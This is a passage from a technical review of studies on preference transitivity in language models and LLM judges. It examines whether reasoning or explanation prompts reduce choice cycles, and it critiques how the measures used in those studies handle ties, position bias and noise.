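where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The means provide the ranking and the variances provide the noise. The fit improved with the size of the model, and the probability that a random triple formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest ones. *Utility Engineering* takes this as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow. Other work has adopted the method, including *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which treats a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences.

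A model that chose decisively but arbitrarily on each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the largest models, with cycle rates below 1%, must be following something close to a ranking on most triples. The decline with size is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive and more often chose the same option when the order was reversed, and by the p(1 − p) formula this alone would reduce the number of cycles. The choice of outcomes also affects the rate, because many random triples drawn from 500 very different outcomes will contain options that are far apart, and these are the easiest to rank consistently.

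### Several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had seven open models compare items within four sets of 50: DeepSeek-R1 14B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Two sets had correct answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life), and two did not (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit). The models saw all 1,225 pairs in each set in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels. Two of the wordings assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

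Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by how often each one won overall and measured, for every triple, how far P(A,C) fell short of the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, they built a null model in which the better item's probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates and never falls as that gap grows. They fitted this curve to each language model's data without assuming a particular shape, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The shortfalls in the real data were significantly larger than those in the simulated data in nearly all cases.

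They repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, in case pooling had created the effect, and still found an excess in every case. Most were small. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. With this much data, a test can detect departures from a single ranking that would rarely produce a cycle.

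Fixing the order of each pair avoids mixing data from two orders, but it leaves the position bias in place. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C, with log-odds that favour A over B by 1, B over C by 1 and A over C by 2, and being listed first adds 1.5 to an option's log-odds. If A always comes before C and C before B, the model picks A over C 97% of the time, C over B 62% of the time, and A over B 92% of the time. Since 92% is less than 97%, strong stochastic transitivity fails, even though the model has one ranking and a constant bias. A constant bias can't explain both results, because it would cancel out in the pooled data, where the test also rejected a single ranking. A bias that varied from pair to pair might explain both.

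Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail when the noise is larger for some options than for others, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as a property of all random utility models. In the Thurstonian formula, let A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Then P(A,B) is 0.60, P(B,C) is 0.84 and P(A,C) is 0.69. The majority answers follow the order of the means, but the strong condition fails because A's large variance makes P(A,C) lower than P(B,C). Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, so the test rejects a simpler model than the one they fitted.

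The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is a mixture of up to five rankings. In each one, every item has a score θ, and the model picks item i over item j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) · 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where α is the share of questions that the model answers by flipping a coin. Before each answer, the model draws one of the rankings according to fixed weights. To check that the additional rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for populations and jokes.

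Gemma 4 needed one ranking for three of the four tasks, but the equivalent of about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 used nearly all five on the car dilemmas, although the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on simulated data.

The factual tasks show that an additional ranking need not represent a different set of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, place Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight places it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The model gets the same fact wrong in more than one way. Recalling the right population while reasoning could plausibly remove those contradictions, but a model comparing jokes has no such fact to recall.

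The mixture explanation fits poorly with the moral-values experiment, in which only 22% of the sets matched any mixture of rankings. The two results are compatible, since a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Chawla and colleagues also say they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across items, and that nothing outside the choice data confirms the rankings they infer. They suggest checking by reading the models' chains of thought.

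For thinking models, the researchers used the answer that followed the reasoning, and for the others they used the direct answer. They never ran the same model with and without reasoning. Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b probably wrote by far the most, since they took between 11 and 89 hours to run while the other four took less than two. On half-lives, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b had the smallest excess shortfalls of the six models with reported results, but on the car dilemmas the three models that probably wrote the most were spread across the range. The models also differ in size and training, so we can't infer much about reasoning from either pattern.

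*Utility Engineering* counted cycles among very different outcomes and found few. The other study looked for any departure from a single, evenly noisy ranking of 50 items of the same kind and found many. Both results could be true of the same model, so the studies disagree less than they seem to. The measured effect of reasoning may also depend on whether the test counts cycles or measures strong stochastic transitivity.

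### How many human cycles are genuine

The dispute over Tversky's experiment is also about telling a genuine cycle from noise. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found them compatible with a fixed ranking plus noise. Regenwetter and colleagues proposed the triangle inequality as a better test, because people might hold several rankings. Researchers later reported violations of the inequality too, and critics replied that a mixture of rankings with additional errors could explain them.

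In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) tried to distinguish genuine cycles from noise using response times. People decide faster and more consistently when they find one option clearly better. By combining how often a person chose each option with how long each choice took, the method can in some cases identify which option the person prefers, whatever the distribution of the noise. If the preferences it identifies form a cycle, no ranking or mixture of rankings can explain them, even with noise added.

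They applied this to two existing datasets in which people had chosen repeatedly between lotteries. Of the cycles for which the method revealed people's preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were genuinely nontransitive. The most common ones resembled Tversky's. People accepted a series of slightly lower payoffs for slightly better odds, then gave up the better odds for a much higher payoff, which returned them to the lottery they had started with.

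These percentages can't be applied to language models, but the method might be if the length of a model's chain of thought could stand in for response time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rely on extensive evidence that people take longer over close decisions, so a researcher would first have to show that models write more when two options are nearly equal. Even then, the method would work only with reasoning on, so it couldn't be used to compare a model that reasons with one that answers immediately.

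## Do cycles become rarer when the same model is allowed to reason?

Tak and colleagues looked for contradictory triples with reasoning on and off. Ajayi and colleagues also compared the two settings, testing whether a model's choices stay in order as one option improves step by step. Buchanan and Foster measured transitivity in models that answered immediately, and separately measured how a reasoning prompt affects position bias. Most of the results favour reasoning, but a model can do well on some of these tests without ranking the options, for example by always picking the first one.

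### Triples with three permitted answers

Tak and colleagues built a questionnaire around four axioms that together guarantee that a chooser maximises expected utility. The axioms are transitivity, completeness (tested by swapping the order of the options), and two about gambles, called continuity and independence. Thinking models did better on it than non-thinking models across several model families and sizes, so the researchers left non-thinking models out of their later analysis of preferences.

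The pooled score is weak evidence about cycles because it includes continuity and independence questions, which have right answers. In one continuity test, the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rises from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. The prompt tells the model to maximise monetary gain, so it should take the sure $20 when p is below 50% and the gamble when p is above 50%. A model that calculates expected values while thinking will get this right, even if its choices between jokes or moral dilemmas are full of cycles. Tak and colleagues also chart the four axioms separately and repeat that thinking models do better, but they give no figure for transitivity alone in their discussion. They also leave the number of triples out of their description of the test, so it is hard to judge the size of any improvement or how much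 of it could be chance.

For each pair in a triple, the model answers "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Tak and colleagues had the models always output the most likely next token, so random sampling can't cause a cycle. However, a model that answers "Indifferent" to every question gets a perfect score for transitivity. So does a model that always picks the first option, at least on the sample triple they print. Its questions are lie or truth, silence or truth, and lie or silence, so picking the first option each time gives the consistent ranking lie, silence, truth.

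Occasional indifference, on the other hand, lowers the score. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C, but replaces each answer with "Indifferent" with probability r, independently of the others. Transitivity fails if the model replaces only its answer about A and C, or if it replaces exactly two of the three answers. The probability of failure is therefore

r(1 − r)² + 3r²(1 − r),

which is 22% at r = 0.2, 50% at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1. Thinking could change the transitivity score simply by changing how often the model calls a tie, with the ranking underneath staying the same.

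The chains of thought that Tak and colleagues publish suggest this could matter. Offered $20 or $30, Qwen3 8B reasoned that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money, and concluded that "Indifferent" was probably the correct response, but then answered that it preferred the $30. When the prompt told it to act angry, it answered "Indifferent" to the same question because it reasoned that an angry person wouldn't care. Offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it reasoned back and forth about interest rates and chose "Indifferent" because the prompt didn't give the rate. These ties came from uncertainty about the task or from the role the model was playing. To interpret the transitivity scores, we would need to know how often each model answered "Indifferent" with thinking on and off.

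### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues turned each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. In an example from the slides that accompany their paper, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is step 4. At step 1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 the person feels happiness more intense than anything they have felt before.

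Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders. The researchers picked out 35 that needed revision, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to screen all 146 candidates. Among other requirements, GPT-5.5 had to prefer the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put the seven shuffled versions in the intended order. The check on whether each step changed only the intended property was much looser. Only nine ladders passed it outright, and the researchers kept another 115 that had inconclusive results but passed the other checks.

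Each model then compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, judging each pair 20 times, using both orders, for about 420,000 choices per model and setting. Each ladder and comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which show how often the model picked each version over the statement. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of these 3,000 curves that never fall from one step to the next.

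A falling curve can be part of a cycle, but only if the model prefers the ladder's higher steps to its lower ones. Suppose a model picks mild happiness (step 3) over the comparison statement "1 alligator is saved from death" 70% of the time, but picks ordinary happiness (step 4) over it only 40% of the time. If the model also prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, its majority choices form a cycle: ordinary happiness beats mild happiness, mild happiness beats the alligator, and the alligator beats ordinary happiness. If it prefers mild happiness to ordinary happiness, its choices fit the ranking mild happiness, alligator, ordinary happiness.

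Even then, a fall in the win rate need not produce a cycle. If the two win rates were 90% and 80%, both kinds of happiness would beat the alligator, and all the majority choices would fit a ranking. The fall would still violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the better version to win at least as often as the worse one. A fall creates a cycle only when the win rate drops from above one half to below it, although the slides describe any fall as a cycle. Strict monotonicity therefore demands more than the absence of cycles, and a gain on it doesn't show how many cycles disappeared.

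Six models took the test both with and without reasoning. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the others were Claude Opus 4.6, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The table's last column shows how often each model chose the higher step when comparing two versions from the same ladder. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Curves that never fall, off → on | Curves with a significant upward trend, off → on | Agreement with the ladder's order, off → on |
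|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 → 58.2 | 86.1 → 76.8 | 95.8 → 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 → 74.3 | 82.3 → 70.0 | 98.4 → 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.2 → 66.3 | 99.0 → 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 80.1 | 63.5 → 58.0 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 → 74.0 | 89.6 → 74.3 | 97.7 → 94.2 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 75.8 | 98.6 → 97.5 |

With reasoning, strict monotonicity rose in five models and fell in GLM-4.5. All the large gains were in the GPT-5.4 family, which improved by 23 points on average, while the other three models lost about one point on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size because Nano with reasoning (58.2%) outscored the full-size GPT-5.4 without it (41.3%). However, this comparison uses only OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that the GPT-5.4 family is overrepresented.

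The percentages also depend on the length of the ladder, because a curve fails if it falls at any of the six steps. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, Nano's scores would mean that about 20% of its steps went down without reasoning and 9% with it. The corresponding figures would be 10% and 5% for Mini, and 14% and 9% for the full-size model.

The output cap in the GPT-5.4 runs is a concern. Ajayi and colleagues asked for high reasoning effort but capped the output at 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for the full-size model, compared with 3,000 for the other models in the table. If the cap covered the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, the models could have run out of tokens on the questions they reasoned about longest. Since the analysis excludes responses without a readable answer, this would have removed the harder comparisons and could have made the remaining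 ones look more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many responses they excluded. The models did apparently write more with reasoning on, since those runs cost four to ten times as much as the runs with reasoning off. The prompt also changed with the reasoning setting.

### Did the models reject the ladders?

All six models usually agreed with the intended order of the steps in each ladder, so disagreement can't explain most of the falls. But even occasional disagreement affects many ladders, because each one involves 42 direct comparisons (21 pairs of steps, each in both orders). Nano matched the intended order in every comparison on only 24 of the 100 ladders without reasoning, and on 64 with it. Some of its apparent contradictions without reasoning may therefore have been consistent with its own, slightly different ordering, and part of its gain may come from accepting the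 intended order more often.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on Nemotron. It raised the model's strict monotonicity by two points, but the number of ladders on which the model agreed with every comparison fell from 47 to 20. If a model prefers step 3 to step 4 in a direct comparison, a curve that rises from step 3 to step 4 counts as a success on the monotonicity test but is evidence against a consistent ranking. Nemotron could therefore have become both more monotone and less transitive.

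### Flat curves also pass

A flat curve also counts as monotone. If a model prefers saving the alligator to every version of happiness, all seven win rates are zero. That preference is consistent, but the comparison could not have revealed an inconsistency, much like a budget task in which the budgets don't overlap. A model that always picks the first option it reads would also produce a flat curve, with a win rate of 50% at every step, because the researchers pooled the two orders. Ajayi and colleagues describe most win rates as close to 0 or 1, so position bias on that scale is unlikely here, and flat curves at 0 or 1 are a more serious possibility.

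Ajayi and colleagues used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test to check whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend. The share of curves with such a trend fell with reasoning in all six models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. They took this as a sign that reasoning didn't improve every aspect of coherence. The drop could also mean that reasoning made the models more decisive, leaving more curves flat at 0 or 1, where they show no trend but still count as monotone.

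Flat curves can't explain all of Nano's gain. The table shows that with reasoning on, 58.2% of Nano's curves never fell and 76.8% had a significant upward trend. These add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the curves must have done both. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% did both. Curves that rose and never fell therefore account for at least 9.7 of the 33 points that Nano gained.

For the other four models that improved, the same calculation doesn't guarantee any such gain. Mini could have had as few as 44.3% of its curves in both groups with reasoning and as many as 54.1% without it, and the range for the full-size GPT-5.4 is wider. Their whole improvement could consist of flat curves. This inference from published totals only shows what is possible, and the individual curves would show whether it happened.

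Extreme probabilities can raise the score a great deal. Suppose a model's true win rate is 99% at all seven steps and each of the 20 answers is an independent draw. Only 31% of such curves will pass, because chance will usually produce a fall somewhere. If the true win rate is 99.9%, then 89% will pass. The score almost triples, although the model is only slightly more decisive and its ranking hasn't changed. In the experiment, the researchers set the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero, so repeated answers probably varied less than this, and the calculation shows only the direction of the effect, not its likely size.

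The lowest score in the study, 10.1% on strict monotonicity, may have a related explanation. It came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained only on text prediction, although 87.4% of that model's curves had a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip could have made a curve fail, whereas 20 sampled answers often give the same win rate at neighbouring steps.

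Another of their tests gives mixed evidence about flat curves. They predicted held-out choices from the step and the comparison statement, and scored the predictions from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (every choice of the ladder's version received a higher predicted probability than every choice of the statement). With reasoning, Nano's score rose from 0.854 to 0.943. But its score with the step labels shuffled also rose, from 0.615 to 0.679, which suggests that its choices also came to depend more on the comparison statement regardless of the step, as they would if more curves were flat. The shuffled score also rose for Mini and Nemotron. For the full-size GPT-5.4, it fell slightly while the unshuffled score rose from 0.913 to 0.939, so flat curves are a less convincing explanation for that model.

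### Uneven gains by subject

The gains from reasoning also varied by subject. In the full-size GPT-5.4, strict monotonicity rose from 56% to 90% for ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. In Mini, it rose from 58% to 86% for global politics and from 29% to 36% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out structure the model already has but can't create it. They suggest that models inherit contradictions about religion and personal freedom from training texts that disagree on those subjects.

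This is based on very few ladders. Religion has only one, which gives 30 curves per model, so the full-size GPT-5.4 went from two monotone curves to three. Personal freedom has three ladders, and life and species has four. Also, Nano gained the most of the GPT-5.4 models despite starting with the lowest score. It should have gained the least if reasoning helped only where a model was already fairly coherent.

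### What a reasoning prompt does to position bias

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity in 12 models that chose between two portfolios by writing a single letter. They corrected for position bias before looking for cycles. Their score covers only triples in which the first two comparisons point in the same direction (A over B and B over C, or the reverse of both), so random answers would score 0.5. Four models scored a perfect 1.000, and all but Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.857) scored above 0.95. For most of these models, reasoning could hardly have made cycles much rarer on this task.

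The wording of the question affected the scores even without reasoning. Qwen3 8B scored 0.957 with the main prompt, 0.940 with a more compact layout and 0.901 with a neutral paraphrase. A difference of 0.05 between prompts with and without an instruction to reason could therefore come from the wording alone.

All these scores come from answers without reasoning, and Buchanan and Foster say a natural next question is whether such preferences remain stable when models deliberate. Their reasoning prompt provides indirect evidence, because it increased the position bias of four small models. In Qwen3 8B, the bias also changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141 in log-odds, so the model went from picking the first of two equally good portfolios 58% of the time to 24%.

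How a stronger tendency to pick the first option affects cycles depends on the order in which the researcher presents the options. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B would produce a cycle among three equally attractive portfolios if its answers were independent and it picked the first option 54% of the time without the reasoning prompt and 93% of the time with it.

| Order of the options | Without the reasoning prompt | With the reasoning prompt |
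|---|---|---|
| A or B, B or C, C or A | 26% | 81% |
| A or B, B or C, A or C | 25% | 6% |
| Random order in each question | 25% | 25% |

The model changes in the same way in every row, but one researcher would find that reasoning triples the number of cycles, another that it removes three quarters of them, and a third that it leaves the number unchanged. The effect would be much smaller for portfolios that clearly differ in quality, because position rarely decides the answer there. The sample triple in Tak and colleagues follows the order in the second row, so if reasoning made a model rely more on position, its score on such triples would tend to improve. Buchanan and Foster's own transitivity score corrects for position, so a stronger position bias would not necessarily lower it.

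### What the three studies jointly show

Reasoning seems to make at least some models respond in a more orderly way when an option improves. The evidence is clearest for GPT-5.4 Nano, where flat curves can't explain the whole gain, although the output cap and the changed prompt might have contributed. GLM-4.5's score fell, so this isn't a general rule, even among models with a reasoning switch. Whether cycles become rarer is less certain. Of the three studies, only the one by Tak and colleagues scores triples directly with thinking on and off, and a model that calls every pair a tie would get full marks on its test.

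Ajayi and colleagues have most of the data needed for a better answer. They could check triples made up of two versions from the same ladder and one comparison statement. With 21 pairs of versions per ladder, 30 comparison statements and 100 ladders, there would be 63,000 triples for each model, with reasoning on and off. Using the model's own choice between the two versions, instead of the ladder's order, would show directly how many of the falls are part of a cycle. They asked about each pair only once in each order, so the closest pairs would need more repetitions.

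## Do language-model judges become more transitive when they explain themselves first?

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one. Judging differs from stating a preference because quality is partly a matter of fact. A wrong date makes an answer worse, whatever the judge likes. But the same test for cycles applies to both judgments and preferences.

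The experiments that had the same judges compare the same pairs with and without explaining themselves first mostly found more contradictions when the judges explained. But much of the increase may come from how the researchers turned verdicts into wins and ties.

### Close answers and tied verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Contradictory verdicts make the ranking depend on the baseline. The researchers ranked 20 models using each of them in turn as the baseline. On average, two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same place.

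To look for contradictions, the researchers took three models' answers to each instruction. In the standard setup, the judge replies with a single token that identifies the better answer, and they used the token's probability as a win rate. They asked the judge about each pair twice in each order and averaged the results, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Of these, 14 are non-transitive: two are cycles, and the other 12 involve ties. The table shows the percentage of instructions with any contradiction, first with the tie rule and then after the researchers dropped it. Without the rule, almost all the remaining contradictions are cycles.

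| Quality gaps (A to B, B to C) | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Small, small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models it was comparing were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse, and the researchers conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive, but that conclusion depends on counting ties. Without ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer contradictions than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four rows. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders often left a win rate near one half. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced contradictions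 by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in a random order.

The researchers also used a soft measure, which works with the win rates themselves. It assumes that each answer has a quality score and that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their scores. The log-odds must then add up:

ln(P(A,C)/P(C,A)) = ln(P(A,B)/P(B,A)) + ln(P(B,C)/P(C,B)).

The measure predicts each win rate from the other two and averages the distance between the predicted and observed rates. For example, if A beats B and B beats C with win rates of 0.8, the odds are each 4 to 1, so A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or a win rate of 0.94. If a judge instead gave A a win rate of 0.8 over C, it would deviate from the prediction without producing a cycle. By this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo did do worse, scoring about 0.26 in all four rows, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

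### Six prompts for the same judge

The researchers then tried six prompts on GPT-4-Turbo with the three closely matched models. Two asked for only a verdict, and four asked for a concise explanation and then the verdict. Some also gave the judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain, or allowed it to declare a tie. The last two columns show the number of instructions out of 805.

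| Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Contradictions, with the tie rule | Contradictions, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60% | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first, checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation first, checklist, ties allowed | 58% | 193 | 139 |

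In *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), every one of these prompts that asked for an explanation at least doubled the number of contradictions. The only improvement, from 68 contradictions to 64, came from a prompt that used a checklist and did not ask for an explanation. The paper describes the improvements from these prompts as limited, which overstates them.

Nearly all of the additional contradictions came from instructions that the researchers call ambiguous, meaning that swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts. On the remaining instructions, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself once in 217 cases when it gave no explanation and once in 301 when it explained itself. The other 152 contradictions under the plain explanation prompt involved a verdict that depended on the order of the answers.

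Oddly, explanations made verdicts less dependent on position but more contradictory, possibly because averaging works less well after an explanation. Suppose a judge that doesn't explain itself gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.625, a clear win for A. A judge that explains itself first has usually settled on a winner by the time it writes the final token, so the probability it gives A will be close to 0 or 1. If its explanations favour A in one order and B in the other, the average is about 0.5, which counts as a tie. The judge might still favour A across many different explanations, but two calls per order at temperature zero would rarely show this.

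A rough calculation suggests this could be enough. Suppose the judge has a fixed ranking, but a share r of its comparisons, chosen independently, end up as near ties. The formula for occasional indifference in the previous section gives contradictions on 8.5% of instructions at r = 0.08 and 18.9% at r = 0.17. The observed rates were 8.4% without an explanation and 19.0% with one. If the researchers drop the tie rule and each near tie falls on a random side, the predicted cycle rates are 3.8% and 7.8%. The observed rates were lower, at 2.9% and 5.8%, but also doubled.

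So explanations could have doubled the contradictions just by doubling the number of near ties. At least for the prompts with a checklist, the researchers instead think that explaining brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Averaging over many explanations in each order would help distinguish the two interpretations, because contradictions caused by too few samples should become rarer.

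### Ten judges on three tasks

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, including versions of Llama, Phi, Gemma and GPT-3.5, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and which of two events in a story happened later.

The transitivity score is the share of randomly chosen sets of five items for which the judge's verdicts contain no cycle. Five items give ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts, of which 120 match a ranking, so a judge choosing at random would score about 12%. The table gives averages over the ten models, without and with a chain of thought.

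| Task | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 91% → 64% | 66% → 64% | 66% → 66% |
| Documents | 87% → 72% | 70% → 74% | 61% → 60% |
| Events | 93% → 70% | 78% → 73% | 68% → 62% |

Transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma 2 9B judging documents, which stayed at 89.9%. Llama 2 7B had the largest fall, from 88% to 41% on events. DeepSeek's chat model fell by less than a point on documents and by 12 to 14 points on the other two tasks.

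The result for events is the most surprising, because events in a story have an order in time, and a judge that placed each one on a timeline could not produce a cycle. If reasoning helps by putting every option on one scale, it should have helped here, but the judges became less transitive and less accurate. On summaries, their judgments matched the human labels as often as before but contradicted each other much more.

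These drops look larger than the one in GPT-4-Turbo partly because a set of five requires ten comparisons, any of which could be wrong. If a judge has a fixed ranking and makes independent errors, an overall score of 90% corresponds to errors in about 1.7% of comparisons, and a score of 69% to errors in about 6%. On triples, the same errors would raise the cycle rate from 1.7% to 5.9%, which is similar to GPT-4-Turbo's rise from 2.9% to 5.8%.

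Liu and colleagues suggest that the additional text leads the judge to use different standards in different comparisons, as when a model compares flats by rent in one conversation and by size in another. Sampling noise is another possibility. When a judge answers directly, they record whichever answer has a probability of at least one half, so chance plays no part. When a judge writes a chain of thought first, the model may sample that text at random, in which case a single verdict may differ from the one it would usually give.

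Another of their results fits both explanations. They generated ten chains of thought for each comparison at a temperature of 0.7, and found that models whose verdicts agreed more often across the ten were also more transitive. Recounting cycles using the majority verdict of the ten would remove much of the sampling noise, so any remaining cycles would be better evidence of a shifting standard.

Position bias also complicates the comparison. The procedure for finding cycles uses each pair in only one order, taken from a fixed list, so a judge that always picked the first item would score 100%. Mistral 7B scored 95% on summaries without a chain of thought, although it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 60% of pairs. Some of the high scores without reasoning may come from position bias, and a judge that relied on it less could score lower. This is unlikely to be the main reason for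 the decline, since the average share of verdicts that stayed the same when the items were swapped only fell from 71% to 70%.

All these judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote explanations only because they were prompted to. A reasoning model might check its verdict more carefully, or it might, like these judges, use a different standard each time. We can't tell which from either experiment.

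### Comparing one judge with another

Many more studies measure cycles in several judges without varying the reasoning. Yu and colleagues, for example, used the same explanation prompt throughout their main experiment and changed only whether the judge could declare a tie. They report that 68% of the answers judged by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max were involved in contradictions, and 77% when ties were allowed.

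That 68% can't be compared with the rates for triples. The researchers drew an arrow between every two answers to a question, or a two-way arrow if swapping the order changed the verdict. They then counted every answer that belonged to a loop of three or more, leaving out groups in which every pair was tied. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and worst answers depends on which comes first. That one tie among 21 pairs puts all seven answers in a loop, so the measure is 100%, even though only five of the 35 triples contain a contradiction and none of those five is a cycle.

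The same study shows how much training can matter with an unchanged prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, 82% of answers were in loops. Training it on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts reduced this to an average of 64%, and first removing the verdicts that caused contradictions reduced it to 50%. So a 30-point gap between two judges could come entirely from their training.

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), the judges compared long answers to questions. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Meta's Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. Gemini is the only one of the three with a built-in reasoning setting, but this comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the models also come from different developers and differ in size, training and sensitivity to position. All three agreed with the human preference 68% to 69%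 of the time. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama and Gemini by about two percentage points and barely changed that of GPT-4o.

These rates also have a different chance level. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the answer shared by the first two comparisons wins both, since the third verdict can't then create a cycle. If they left such triples out of the rate, a judge that flipped coins would violate transitivity in 33% of the rest, rather than 25% of all triples.

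Even judges of the same general type can differ about fivefold in how often their preferences form cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four instruction-tuned models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, the share of triples that formed a cycle was 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1.

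The cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. The median document had at most one cycle among its 56 triples, but one had 17 when Mistral was the judge, close to the maximum of 20 possible with eight summaries. The frequency of cycles also varied with the criterion. Llama produced at least one cycle on 33% of documents when judging coherence and on 67% when judging fluency. Gupta and Kumar point out that the summaries are almost uniformly fluent, so a judge has little basis for distinguishing them.

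## Do budget choices become more consistent when the model reasons?

The main studies of budget choices leave this question open, because none of them gives a model the same budgets with reasoning on and off. Andrews reviewed GARP tests on language models in August 2026 and listed no such comparison, and none has come to light elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that GARP tests are also missing for models trained with several newer methods of learning from preference data. The available experiments vary the layout of the task, the wording of the prices or the role the model plays. One small project included reasoning models, but its scoring formula appears to be wrong.

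Research on forecasting gives a reason not to assume that reasoning makes budget choices more consistent. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for logically linked probabilities, such as the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't, and found substantial contradictions even in models that used extended reasoning.

### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

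*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods, given the return per point for each. In the risk task, a point might return $0.80 in asset A and $0.20 in asset B, but only one asset would pay out, each with a 50% chance. In the other tasks, the two goods were money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The prompt included the instruction to "only tell me" the number of points, so the model wrote no reasoning.

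The researchers ran each task 100 times, then changed the format in two ways. In one version, they inverted the prices without changing the budgets, so "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". In the other, the model picked from a list of 11 options.

| Task | Runs with no GARP violation | Average CCEI | Average CCEI, inverted prices | Average CCEI, 11 options |
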